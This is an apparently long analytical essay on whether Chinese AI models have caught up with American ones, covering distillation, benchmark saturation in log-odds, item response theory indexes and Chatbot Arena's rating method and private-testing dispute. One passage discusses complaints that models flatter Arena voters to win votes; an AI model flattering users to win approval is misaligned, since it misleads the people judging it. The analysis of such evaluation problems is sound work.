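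Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the American research institute Ai2, agrees about reinforcement learning but gives distillation a somewhat larger role. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese labs, he said that copying from the best model could bring massive gains in a particular skill that a lab had not yet developed. But he did not consider distillation crucial, or think anyone could easily convert its effect into months of lag. As a precedent for a distilled model surpassing its teacher, he cited Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was once better than the larger Opus, in his view largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus.

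Lambert later argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation was losing importance as labs did more reinforcement learning. He thought Claude Fable 5 had come out too late to have contributed much to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher model.

Lambert (2026) says in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that people overlook the market for training environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practice. Labs that follow, often Chinese ones, buy these environments later at a steep discount, as in AI Proem's account of expert-labeled data. Lambert called it "incredibly naive" to think that Chinese labs keep up only by overfitting to benchmarks. But he also presumes that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than American labs do, and he expects open models to be perpetually catching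 up. On those two points he is close to Ihle.

People in this camp disagree about whether Chinese labs are unusually efficient. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst, told Fortune that a shortage of chips had pushed them to find a form of attention (the calculation by which a model relates each piece of text to the others) with about a tenth of the complexity. China's foreign ministry likewise credited "self-reliance" when American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September. Lambert finds the efficiency argument misleading and thinks the Chinese labs are probably only slightly more efficient. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that reasoning models and many other major innovations came from companies with plenty of computing power, and finds no reason to expect labs with less of it to innovate faster.

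In *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worse for independent Chinese labs than for large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have valuable data of their own. According to Lambert's *The distillation panic*, Xu has also suggested that the United States might benefit from letting some distillation continue, because labs that depend on copying will never learn to take the lead. That argument holds only if distillation matters more than Millidge thinks it does. Lambert wants American companies to stop Chinese labs from hacking or tricking their services into revealing more than intended, and considers this important for keeping the American lead.

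### Questions of fact behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute comes down to five questions.

- Do the tests still separate the models? Saturation can hide a large lead, but it may not explain the whole narrowing. scaling01 converted scores on the Artificial Analysis index to log-odds, a scale with no ceiling, and Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster peak rates of improvement than the American labs.
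- What do users' votes reward? A near-tie on Arena is evidence of near-equal ability only if voters can tell which model is more able and vote accordingly.
- Do the results hold on private tests? Ihle and Lebovic both used them and came to different conclusions, Ihle from eight benchmarks and Lebovic from ten hacking scenarios. The way people run private tests is also in dispute. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, objects that CAISI and Epoch AI give models a bare command line and a fixed budget instead of the coding tools that developers train them to use. Ihle adds that testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve slightly degraded versions.
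- How much does distillation contribute? If it contributes a great deal, Chinese progress should slow markedly once American companies manage to block it. Millidge expects that it would not.
- Which models and dates does the comparison use? It can include only public models or also those that companies are holding back. The starting date can even reverse the trend. Stanford HAI saw the gap close after 2023, while Ihle found that it was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since. Bloomberg Intelligence saw it shrink from 15% to 3% during 2026. About half of that drop came after May, and Ihle published his analysis late that month, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were out.

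## Saturated benchmarks and shrinking percentage gaps

By the end of 2024, the best American scores on MMLU, MATH and HumanEval were near 90% or higher, so saturation may explain part of the narrowing of the gap that Stanford HAI found on these benchmarks. Converting the scores to log-odds, which have no ceiling, gives a rough idea of how much it explains.

### Why a constant lag can look like catching up

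A model that solves 80% of its tasks has 4 to 1 odds of success. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here about 1.4. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the log-odds as much as going from 50% to 91%.

Suppose that a model's chance of solving a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The log-odds that a model solves a task are θ − δ, where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the leader's ability grows by 0.2 a month and the follower is always seven months behind, the follower trails by 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 log-odds. The leader's odds of solving any given task are then always about four times the follower's. The table shows both models' scores on an easy test (δ = 0) and a hard one (δ = 5).

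| Month | Leader's ability | Easy test: leader, follower | Gap | Hard test: leader, follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 67%, 33% | 34 points | 1.3%, 0.3% | 1 point |
| 11.5 | 3 | 95%, 83% | 12 points | 12%, 3% | 9 points |
| 21.5 | 5 | 99%, 97% | 2 points | 50%, 20% | 30 points |

The follower was seven months behind the leader throughout, but it would appear to have almost caught up in under two years if measured only by the easy test, and to be falling further behind if measured only by the hard one.

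The gap in points shrinks because extra ability adds fewer points near the top of the scale. If p is the score as a fraction and ability is measured in log-odds, a small gain in ability raises the score by p(1 − p) times that gain. That is a rate of 25 points per unit of log-odds when the score is 50%, about 5 when it is 95%, and about 1 when it is 99%. The leader reaches the flat part of the curve first, while the follower is still on the steep part. Near the ceiling, the point gap in this example halves every three and a half months.

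Percentage gaps therefore mean little without the underlying scores. The gap reported by Bloomberg Intelligence fell from 15% to 3% during 2026, which could reflect a great deal of Chinese progress or hardly any progress relative to US models, depending on how close scores on its tests were to the maximum.

### How quickly tests fill up

Real models have improved at about the pace in the example. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the top score rose from 38.8% to 87.7% in about a year, according to Stanford HAI. That is a gain of 2.4 log-odds, or 0.2 a month. Scores on MMMU rose more slowly, from 59.4% to 78.2%, a gain of 0.9 log-odds in a year.

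At 0.2 logits a month, the leading model takes 22 months to go from 10% to 90% on a test whose tasks are all equally hard. Scores rise more slowly on tests whose tasks vary widely in difficulty. On MATH, the top score took about four years to rise from 6.9% in 2021 to 97.9% in January 2025.

Researchers have tried to write tests that stay difficult as models improve. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,700 expert-level questions, they rejected every question that an existing model could answer. The best model in the first results scored 8.8%. A year later, Stanford HAI reported that frontier models had gained 30 points in one year. Some of that gain may have been easy to get, because the filter had removed the questions that models could already answer.

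Stanford HAI wrote in its 2025 edition that even new, harder tests often stay relevant for only a few years. The highlights of the 2026 edition say that tests meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months, though the chapter's main text still says a few years. As an example, the 2026 edition reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% to nearly 100% in 2025, but these figures appear to be percentages of the human baseline. The same chapter lists GPT-5.1, from November 2025, as solving about 76% of the problems.

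Index makers respond by replacing the tests. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 from version 4.0 of its index, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. AIME 2025 lasted roughly a year, since its problems come from the 2025 mathematics competition and the new version includes GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GPT-5.2 led the new version with a score of 51, and the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-4.7, scored 42.

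Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one can also mislead, in the opposite direction. The harder test moves the leading scores back toward the middle of the range, where a given difference in ability produces the largest difference in points. The measured gap can therefore jump even if the American models' lead in ability has not changed.

### The AI Index gaps in log-odds

Stanford HAI gave figures for the four US–China gaps and the record scores, but not for the Chinese scores. Subtracting each gap from the American record gives an estimate of the Chinese score, if Stanford HAI used that record in its comparison. For MMMU, the estimates are 45.9% at the end of 2023 and 70.1% at the end of 2024.

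Even where the American score is uncertain, the point gap sets a minimum for the gap in log-odds. A given point gap is smallest in log-odds when the two scores are equally far above and below 50%. The 24.3-point gap on MATH at the end of 2023 was therefore at least 0.99 log-odds.

| Test | Point gap, end of 2023 | Point gap, end of 2024 | Log-odds gap, end of 2023 | Log-odds gap, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
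| MMMU | 13.5 | 8.1 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| MATH | 24.3 | 1.6 | at least 0.99 | 0.29 to 0.58 |
| MMLU, as published | 17.5 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| MMLU, including o1-preview | 17.5 | 3.8 | 1.05 | 0.44 |
| HumanEval | 31.6 | 3.7 | at least 1.31 | unknown |

MMMU scores were the furthest from the maximum, so the MMMU figures are the most reliable. The gap between US and Chinese models on this benchmark shrank by 40% when measured in percentage points and by 22% when measured in log-odds, or roughly half as much.

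Measured in percentage points, the gap on MATH shrank by 93%. In log-odds, it shrank by at least 71% if the American score was o1's 94.8%, or by at least 41% if it was the 97.9% that OpenAI's o3-mini reached in January 2025. Both log-odds estimates assume that the comparison included the best American model and that the answer key is correct. If so, a good part of the convergence was real.

For MMLU, the published figures barely change when converted. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, so a 17.5-point gap puts the best Chinese model at 68.9%. sourc.dev's *Highest Benchmark*, a list of scores, gives DeepSeek-V3 88.5%, so a gap of 0.3 points implies an American score of 88.8%. The American score would then have risen by only 2.4 points in a year and the Chinese one by almost 20, which a ceiling at 100% can't explain.

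But Stanford HAI's own chapter lists an MMLU score of 92.3% for OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The comparison probably left that score out, because otherwise a gap of 0.3 points would mean that a Chinese model had reached 92.0%, well above DeepSeek-V3. With o1-preview included, the gap at the end of 2024 was 3.8 points, and the US lead in log-odds fell by 58% instead of nearly vanishing.

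Even this estimate is unreliable, because MMLU no longer ranks the best models well. OpenAI's finished o1 scored 90.8%, less than its preview version, although the finished model did much better on MATH, GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. Developers' MMLU scores have also differed from academic researchers' measurements by as much as five points, more than the whole 3.8-point gap. On sourc.dev's list, DeepSeek-V3 is slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an American model almost 14 months newer. Differences in how developers ran the test may explain that.

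Log-odds become noisy near a benchmark's ceiling, as HumanEval shows. The highest score that Stanford HAI recorded on it was 100%, which has infinite log-odds. The test has only 164 problems, so a gap of 3.7 points amounts to six problems. The best American model's lead was 1.1 log-odds if it solved 161 problems and 1.4 if it solved 162. The lead at the end of 2023 was at least 1.3, so whether the gap seems to have narrowed or widened could depend on a single problem.

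The standard error of a model's log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the proportion the model answers correctly. On a test of 164 questions, the error is 0.16 when the model scores 50% and 0.46 when it scores 97%. 100 questions that a model answers correctly 99% of the time measure its ability about as precisely as four questions that it answers correctly half the time.

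Harder versions of the saturated tests are more informative. BigCodeBench tests whether models can write programs that combine functions from 139 software libraries. On its hard tasks, o1 led with 35.5% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 33.8%, a difference of 0.08 log-odds. Both scores were far below 100%, so saturation does not explain the near-tie.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer choices per question, DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.9% and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 80.3%, a gap of 0.26 in log-odds. DeepSeek-R1 then took first place with 84.0%, though the ranking did not include the full o1, which might have scored higher. Still, the two tests support the conclusion from MMMU and MATH that Chinese models did catch up on these skills, but by less than the shrinking percentage gaps suggest.

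### Mistakes in the answer key

Some tests have a ceiling below 100% because their answer keys contain mistakes. If 5% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%. The correction then has to use the distance from 95%, so ln(p/(0.95 − p)) replaces ln(p/(1 − p)).

Critics have long said that MMLU contains erroneous questions. Since the top score is 92.3%, the share of questions with wrong answers in the key is unlikely to be much above 8%, because a model matches a wrong answer only if it guesses, makes the same mistake as the key's writer, or has seen the key in training. The next table repeats the MMLU calculation, including o1-preview, for three shares below this rough limit.

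| Assumed share of wrong keys | Log-odds gap, end of 2023 | Log-odds gap, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 1.34 | 0.92 |
| 7% | 1.52 | 1.90 |

If the answer key is perfect, the gap fell by more than half. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, the gap fell by less than a third, and if 7% are wrong, it grew. The MMLU scores alone therefore can't show whether Chinese models got closer to US models in 2024.

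Measured error rates would settle this, but the best-known figures are easy to misread. Stanford HAI, citing a review by Truong and colleagues (2025), reports that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The review used statistical patterns in models' answers to find suspicious questions, which experts then checked.

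The 42% can't be the share of GSM8K questions with wrong answers, because a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 97.7% on that test. The vertical axis of Stanford HAI's chart is labeled "Precision@50", which means the share of the 50 questions ranked most suspicious by a method that are actually bad. Stanford HAI says the method was up to 84% precise, and 42 out of 50 is 84%. The numbers in the chart are therefore probably counts of bad questions among the 50 most suspicious ones on each test. If so, GSM8K has dozens of bad questions, but the chart doesn't give an error rate for the whole test.

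### Putting many tests on one scale

Item response theory avoids the need to correct each test separately. CAISI uses its simplest form, the one-parameter model. If model i has ability θ_i and task j has difficulty δ_j, the chance of success is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j).

A computer uses the formula from the example above to work backward from the results, looking for the model abilities and task difficulties that best predict which models solved which tasks. A model gets a high ability if it solves tasks that most others fail. Tasks that every strong model solves get a low difficulty and hardly affect the ranking at the top, so no one has to remove saturated tests. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

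The statistical model assumes that one number can describe an AI model's ability. This implies that the difference in log-odds between two AI models is the same on every task, because the task's difficulty cancels out. In practice, the difference varies by task. CAISI's scores put GPT-5.5 ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 1.5 log-odds on the PortBench programming test but by only 0.3 on FrontierScience, a test of expert-level science questions.

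Progress within one country's models is just as uneven across benchmarks. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI gained 2.5 log-odds on MATH but only 0.3 on MMLU. An overall rating averages over these differences, so it depends on which tests it includes. CAISI gives equal weight to five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A rating that gave more weight to mathematics and less to hacking would have shown DeepSeek V4 Pro closer to GPT-5.5.

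The one-parameter model also doesn't account for guessing or wrong answer keys. A weak AI model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, and a strong one can have a correct answer marked wrong because of an error in the key.

CAISI fits individual tasks because averages over a whole test can hide differences between models. On a test where half the tasks are easy (δ = −3) and half are hard (δ = 3), a leading model with an ability of 0.7 solves almost all the easy tasks and few of the hard ones, averaging 53%. A model 1.4 log-odds behind averages 47%. Converting these two averages to log-odds gives a gap of 0.27, about a fifth of the true gap.

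The log-odds gaps calculated above for MMLU, MMMU and MATH probably understate the American lead because they use whole-test averages. The size of the understatement can change as the models improve, so some of the convergence that remains in the log-odds gaps may still be an artifact of averaging.

Epoch AI's ECI also uses whole-test scores, but it deals with this problem by giving each benchmark its own slope, α. The predicted score of model i on benchmark b is

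σ(α_b(θ_i − δ_b)).

The ECI gives a steep slope to a test made up of very similar tasks, because models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them within a narrow range of ability. A mixed test like the one just described gets a gentle slope, so a small difference in scores on it counts as a large difference in ability. The scale's unit is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then scoring every other model relative to those two.

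Even with the slope, the ECI still assumes that each model has a single ability and that each test has a ceiling of 100%. If Chinese developers tune their models to the public benchmarks in the index, the index will overrate those models. Some estimates also rest on little evidence. Epoch AI puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 143.8, with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. That range covers more points than the whole frontier gains in a year.

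### The gap on the ECI

The ECI has no upper limit, so it is a useful check on the AI Index percentages. The gaps below come from scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. Each row compares the best American model with the best Chinese model among those on Epoch AI's list released by the date shown.

| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2023 | GPT-4, 126.2 | ChatGLM2-6B, 98.2 | 28.0 |
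| End of 2023 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Yi-34B, 117.0 | 9.2 |
| End of May 2024 | GPT-4o, 128.8 | DeepSeek-V2, 124.6 | 4.2 |
| End of 2024 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | 9.6 |
| End of January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
| End of July 2025 | o3-pro, 147.5 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 2.7 |
| End of April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 10.7 |
| Mid-August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 |

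The gap shrank most in the second half of 2023, before the narrowing became a political issue. The June 2023 figure may exaggerate the drop, because the only Chinese models in Epoch AI's list at that point were small.

The ECI gap did not shrink between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, while the AI Index percentage gaps nearly vanished. The 90% intervals for GPT-4 and Yi-34B are each about ten points wide, so a moderate change in either direction is possible. o1 is probably the main reason for the discrepancy. Among models without its reasoning training, the best American one in December 2024 was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 135.2 on the ECI, only two points above DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had almost caught up with the older kind of model by the time OpenAI had built a new lead with o1, and R1 closed most of that lead in January 2025.

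Since the end of 2023, the gap has varied between about 3 and 11 points without a clear trend. It falls when a Chinese company releases a strong model and rises again with the next American one. Many claims that China had caught up date from early 2025, when the gap was close to its smallest.

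## Chatbot Arena ratings and the 2.7% lead

Stanford HAI based its statement that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" on an American lead of 2.7% on Arena. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. An Arena rating has no maximum, so it can't saturate as a test score can. But the percentage has no meaning by itself, and the difference in points depends heavily on what people ask the models and how they vote.

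### How votes become ratings

University researchers launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023 through a group called LMSYS. The project later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two models without seeing their names, and votes for one or for a tie. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

Ranking models by their share of wins would favor those that happened to face weak opponents. Since December 2023, Arena has instead used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each AI model i a strength β_i and assumes that

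P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

This is the formula CAISI uses for test results, with an opponent in place of a task. A computer looks for the strengths that best predict all the votes. Two models can therefore get comparable ratings without ever having met, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents or a chain of matches links them. Arena then converts each strength to a rating:

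R = 1000 + (400/ln 10) × β.

Combining the two formulas gives the expected win rate of a model that leads by d rating points:

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 39 points corresponds to a win rate of 55.6%, a lead of 100 points to 64%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 39 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of Arena, gives the standard error of a rating as about 347/√n after n votes against evenly matched opponents. With 9,408 votes, the 95% margin is about 7 points either way, the same margin LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) listed for Claude Opus 4.1. If both ratings in March 2026 had margins of that size, the margin on the difference was about 10 points. The 5-point American lead that Stanford HAI's newer edition gives for February 2025 is too small to show which country was ahead.

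### Percentages of a rating

The 1,000 in the rating formula is an arbitrary constant. If Arena had chosen 2,000, the two models would have had 2,503 and 2,464 points, and the American lead would have been 1.6%. With a constant of zero, they would have had 503 and 464 points, and the lead would have been 8.4%. The expected win rate would have been 55.6% in every case.

The percentage also tends to shrink over time. Better models get higher ratings, so the same lead in points is divided by a larger number. A lead of 102 points is 9.3% of 1,100 but 7.0% of 1,464.

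The table converts all of Stanford HAI's US–China figures to win rates. Stanford HAI did not give the ratings for January 2024, but its chart runs from 1,100 to 1,400, so the 9.26% lead must have been between 102 and 119 points.

| Date | US lead in points | US lead as published | US lead if the constant were zero | Expected US win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 102 to 119 | 9.26% | 42% to 102% | 64% to 66% |
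| February 2025, first edition | 23 | 1.70% | 6.4% | 53% |
| February 2025, next edition | 5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 51% |
| March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 8.4% | 56% |

After the conversion, the gap still narrows during 2024 and widens later. At the start of 2024, the best American model would have won about two votes in three against the best Chinese one, and 13 months later only slightly more than half.

Arena corrected the ratings in the last two rows for style, but not those in the first two. The newer edition makes it possible to compare corrected ratings alone. Stanford HAI reports that in May 2023 GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, the American Vicuna-13B, by 174 points. The top Chinese model at the time, ChatGLM-6B, was also open-weight, so it trailed GPT-4 by at least 174 points, which gives GPT-4 an expected win rate of at least 73% against it. In the corrected ratings, the expected American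 win rate fell from at least 73% in 2023 to 51% in early 2025 and then rose to 56%.

Some readers treated the 2.7% like a gap in test scores. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the United States led on model performance "by less than three percentage points", after citing gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on benchmarks in 2023. Those earlier gaps were differences in the share of questions answered correctly, so they can't be meaningfully compared with a percentage of an Arena rating. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) used the 2.7% to tell investors that performance at the top of the leaderboard was effectively at parity.

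### Easy prompts and ties

A win rate of 56% does not reveal how different two models' abilities are, because many prompts are easy enough for both. Suppose that voters pick the better answer when only one model answers well, and otherwise choose at random. If the stronger model answers a share p of the prompts well and the weaker one a share q, the stronger one wins

1/2 + (p − q)/2

of the votes. A lead of 39 rating points then means that p is about 11 percentage points higher than q. The table shows three pairs of models that would all be 39 points apart.

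| Prompts the stronger model answers well | Prompts the weaker model answers well | Ratio of their odds of answering well |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 49% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 79% | 2.4 |
| 99% | 88% | about 14 |

In spring 2026, CAISI found more than a tenfold difference in odds between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A difference that large could appear on Arena as a lead of around 40 points if users' prompts were easy enough, because the prompts can be saturated even though Arena ratings have no ceiling.

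Arena's prompts are unlike the work on which frontier models are most likely to differ. Singh and colleagues note a 12,000-character limit, which rules out long documents and large software projects. They also describe users as mostly developers who like puzzles and mathematics problems. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The share of prompts on mathematics and coding has grown, which should make the ratings more sensitive to differences in ability.

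The near-tie is accurate for someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions. If both models answer such questions well, it hardly matters which one they use. But the near-tie doesn't show that the models are also nearly equal at research or hacking, which few Arena users try to do in a short chat.

The ratings can mislead even about users' own prompts if voters miss errors. A program with a subtle bug may look as good as a correct one, and most volunteers won't make the effort to check a long proof. Stanford HAI acknowledges that users' preferences may not match correctness. The Decoder cited a critic of Arena who found Claude 3.5 among the best models for daily use, although it ranked much lower on the site. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that people voting quickly can miss qualities they would notice if they worked with a model for longer.

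Ties also narrow rating gaps if Arena uses the usual method of counting each tie as half a win for both models. Suppose one model wins 60% of the votes in which users pick a winner. Its lead would be 70 points without ties, but 47 if a third of all votes were ties. With the same share of ties, the 39-point lead in March 2026 would mean that users who picked a winner chose the American model about 58% of the time.

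Arena has since changed the mix of votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models and counting the votes in which the user picks a winner. It also planned to add votes collected this way since March. Prompts in these chats are longer and harder on average, and more of them involve coding. Fewer ties and harder prompts should both spread the ratings out, so the American lead could have grown after May without any change in the models.

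In the new votes, users favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. Arena estimated both biases and removed them from the ratings.

### Length, formatting and flattery

Users may also vote for an answer because of how it looks. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced "style control", which adjusts for the length of an answer and for its headers, bold text and lists. It adds the differences in these features to the formula for the expected win rate:

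P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(β_i − β_j + γ·s)),

where s is the difference in style between the two answers and γ measures how much voters care about it. The computer estimates γ together with the strengths. If long answers win more often than the strengths of their models would suggest, γ accounts for the extra wins and the models' ratings no longer include them.

Style control may be why the American lead for February 2025 fell from 23 points in Stanford HAI's first edition to 5 in the next. That would happen if style had raised the rating of the Google model that led in the first edition more than it raised DeepSeek-R1's. Arena may also have collected more votes between the two editions, which could have changed the ratings.

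Style seems to affect individual votes only moderately. In an analysis of Arena votes published on a personal website, ascl1u tried to predict the winner from style alone. The predictions ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but style explained only about 4% of the variation in votes. Length mattered most, followed by bold text and paragraph structure. Bullet points slightly reduced an answer's chances of winning.

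Flattery had no detectable effect in that analysis, despite widespread complaints that models please voters by praising them. However, an automatic score may miss subtler flattery, and Arena's style control does not cover flattery or a confident or friendly tone. A small effect can also matter if it is consistent. If one model's style won it an extra 3% of all votes against an equally able rival, it would gain about 20 rating points, half of the American lead in March 2026.

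### Private testing and access to data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues argued that Arena had let a few large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result, and had given them more of the users' prompts. The study combined records of about 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete on Arena.

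Arena removes private models from the data it publishes. To find them, the researchers ran a program on the site from January to March 2025 that collected 5,864 battles and asked the models who had made them. They found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They could not identify the developer of another 14 private models. The attributions rely on the models' own answers, so some could be wrong.

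Picking the highest of several ratings produces an overestimate even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner has usually been lucky. For N versions, the researchers estimated the gain as

√(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N),

where σ_true is the spread in the versions' real strength on Arena and σ_noise is the random error from a limited number of votes. After 3,000 votes for each version, σ_noise is about 6 points. For 50 identical versions, the formula gives a gain of 18 points. It somewhat overstates the average of the highest result, which would be about 14 points.

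LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points for the same number of tests and votes, and says it fades to zero as new users vote on the released model. The two sides' estimates for identical versions therefore differ by only a few points.

They disagree much more about versions that are not identical. If the versions' real strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula gives a gain of nearly 60 points for 50 versions, and most of that gain remains after new votes come in. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It also argued that a company that finds and releases its best version has released a better model.

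LMArena is right that most of this larger gain is not measurement error, since voters do prefer the chosen version. But they may prefer it for reasons that matter little outside Arena. A company that can try 27 versions also has an advantage over one that tries a single version, even if both are equally good at building models.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, a difference LMArena correctly attributed to noise. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059. Those ratings had margins of error of about 20 to 30 points, so part of the difference may have been luck. Still, the 38-point gap between two candidates for the same release is nearly as large as the US–China lead in March 2026.

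The second advantage was data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data on Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% and that the paper had left out the open-weight ones. Adding the paper's 8.9% for fully open-source models to its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

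Some Arena prompts recur from month to month, so earlier prompts can help a developer prepare for later ones. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, using Arena conversations for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

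| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Going from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent is a gain of about 205 points on Arena's scale. The models' general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, did not improve. LMArena pointed out that another AI model judged the answers instead of human voters, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena rankings across existing models, but that correlation could weaken once a developer trains for ArenaHard's kind of prompt. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at answering Arena-style prompts without knowing more, but it doesn't show that any company in the US–China comparison did this.

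### Which country's models benefited

LMArena denied favoring anyone. It said any developer could submit as many private versions as it had capacity to test, and that larger companies submit more because they build more models. It noted that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* had mentioned previews of new models since March 2024. Developers still used private testing unequally, and most of the heavy users were American.

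The next table shows what Singh and colleagues found on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. The last column gives the largest share of a single day's battles that any one of a company's models appeared in. The researchers saw only 100 to 200 battles on most days, so these shares are rough.

| Company | Country | Private versions found | Highest daily share of battles |
|---|---|---|---|
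| Meta | US | 27 | 18% |
| Google | US | 10 | 34% |
| Amazon | US | 7 | 16% |
| OpenAI | US | 2 | 34% |
| xAI | US | 1 | 22% |
| Anthropic | US | 0 | 16% |
| Alibaba | China | 1 | 15% |
| StepFun | China | 1 | 6% |
| DeepSeek | China | 0 | 13% |
| Tencent | China | 0 | 10% |

Both advantages therefore favored American companies overall, which would make the American lead look larger than it was, whereas easy prompts and ties make it look smaller. The effect may have been substantial in February 2025, when a Google model led the best Chinese one by 23 points. Choosing the highest-rated of ten identical versions after 3,000 votes each would have added about 10 points at first, although the researchers did not establish how Google chose the model it released.

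The case is weaker for the March 2026 lead because the American model in that comparison came from Anthropic, and Singh and colleagues had found no private versions from Anthropic a year earlier. Practices may have changed since. After the dispute, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

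The languages of users' prompts probably did not cause the narrowing during 2024 either. Prompts in Chinese rose to 16.4% of the total in March 2024, when Arena introduced a separate Chinese ranking, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. If Chinese models do relatively well in Chinese, this fall would have hurt their overall ratings while they were catching up.

### Rankings since March 2026

In March 2026, only one of the top 15 models in Arena's text ranking was Chinese, but those 15 models were within about 46 points of one another. By mid-August, according to 0dev's *Anthropic Dominates Arena LLM Leaderboard as Chinese Models Maintain Strong Positions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max eighth and Moonshot's Kimi K3 twelfth. Ranks are a poor measure of the gap between models, since a few points can separate several places. The August ranks are also out of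 date, because in September Arena added three American models, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Kimi K3's win in Arena's front-end coding tests in July showed that the American lead does not always grow on more demanding work. Users in these tests ask for a web page or application and vote on the results. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the skill being tested as making an appealing application that works as the user intended. Users can easily see whether a page looks good and its buttons work, but not whether the code is secure or easy to maintain. The win is therefore good evidence about building websites, but weaker evidence about software engineering in general.

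In June 2026, Arena also started a ranking for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out longer jobs. The ranking is based partly on users' behavior, such as whether they download the finished files or ask the model to try again. Arena soon found that some of its scoring had hidden the strengths of the best models. One score measured how well a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Another measured how quickly a model recovered from a failed command, and it left out sessions with no failed commands. Arena changed the first score in September and the second in October, and many models' results on the second shifted.

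## Results on tests the developers did not choose

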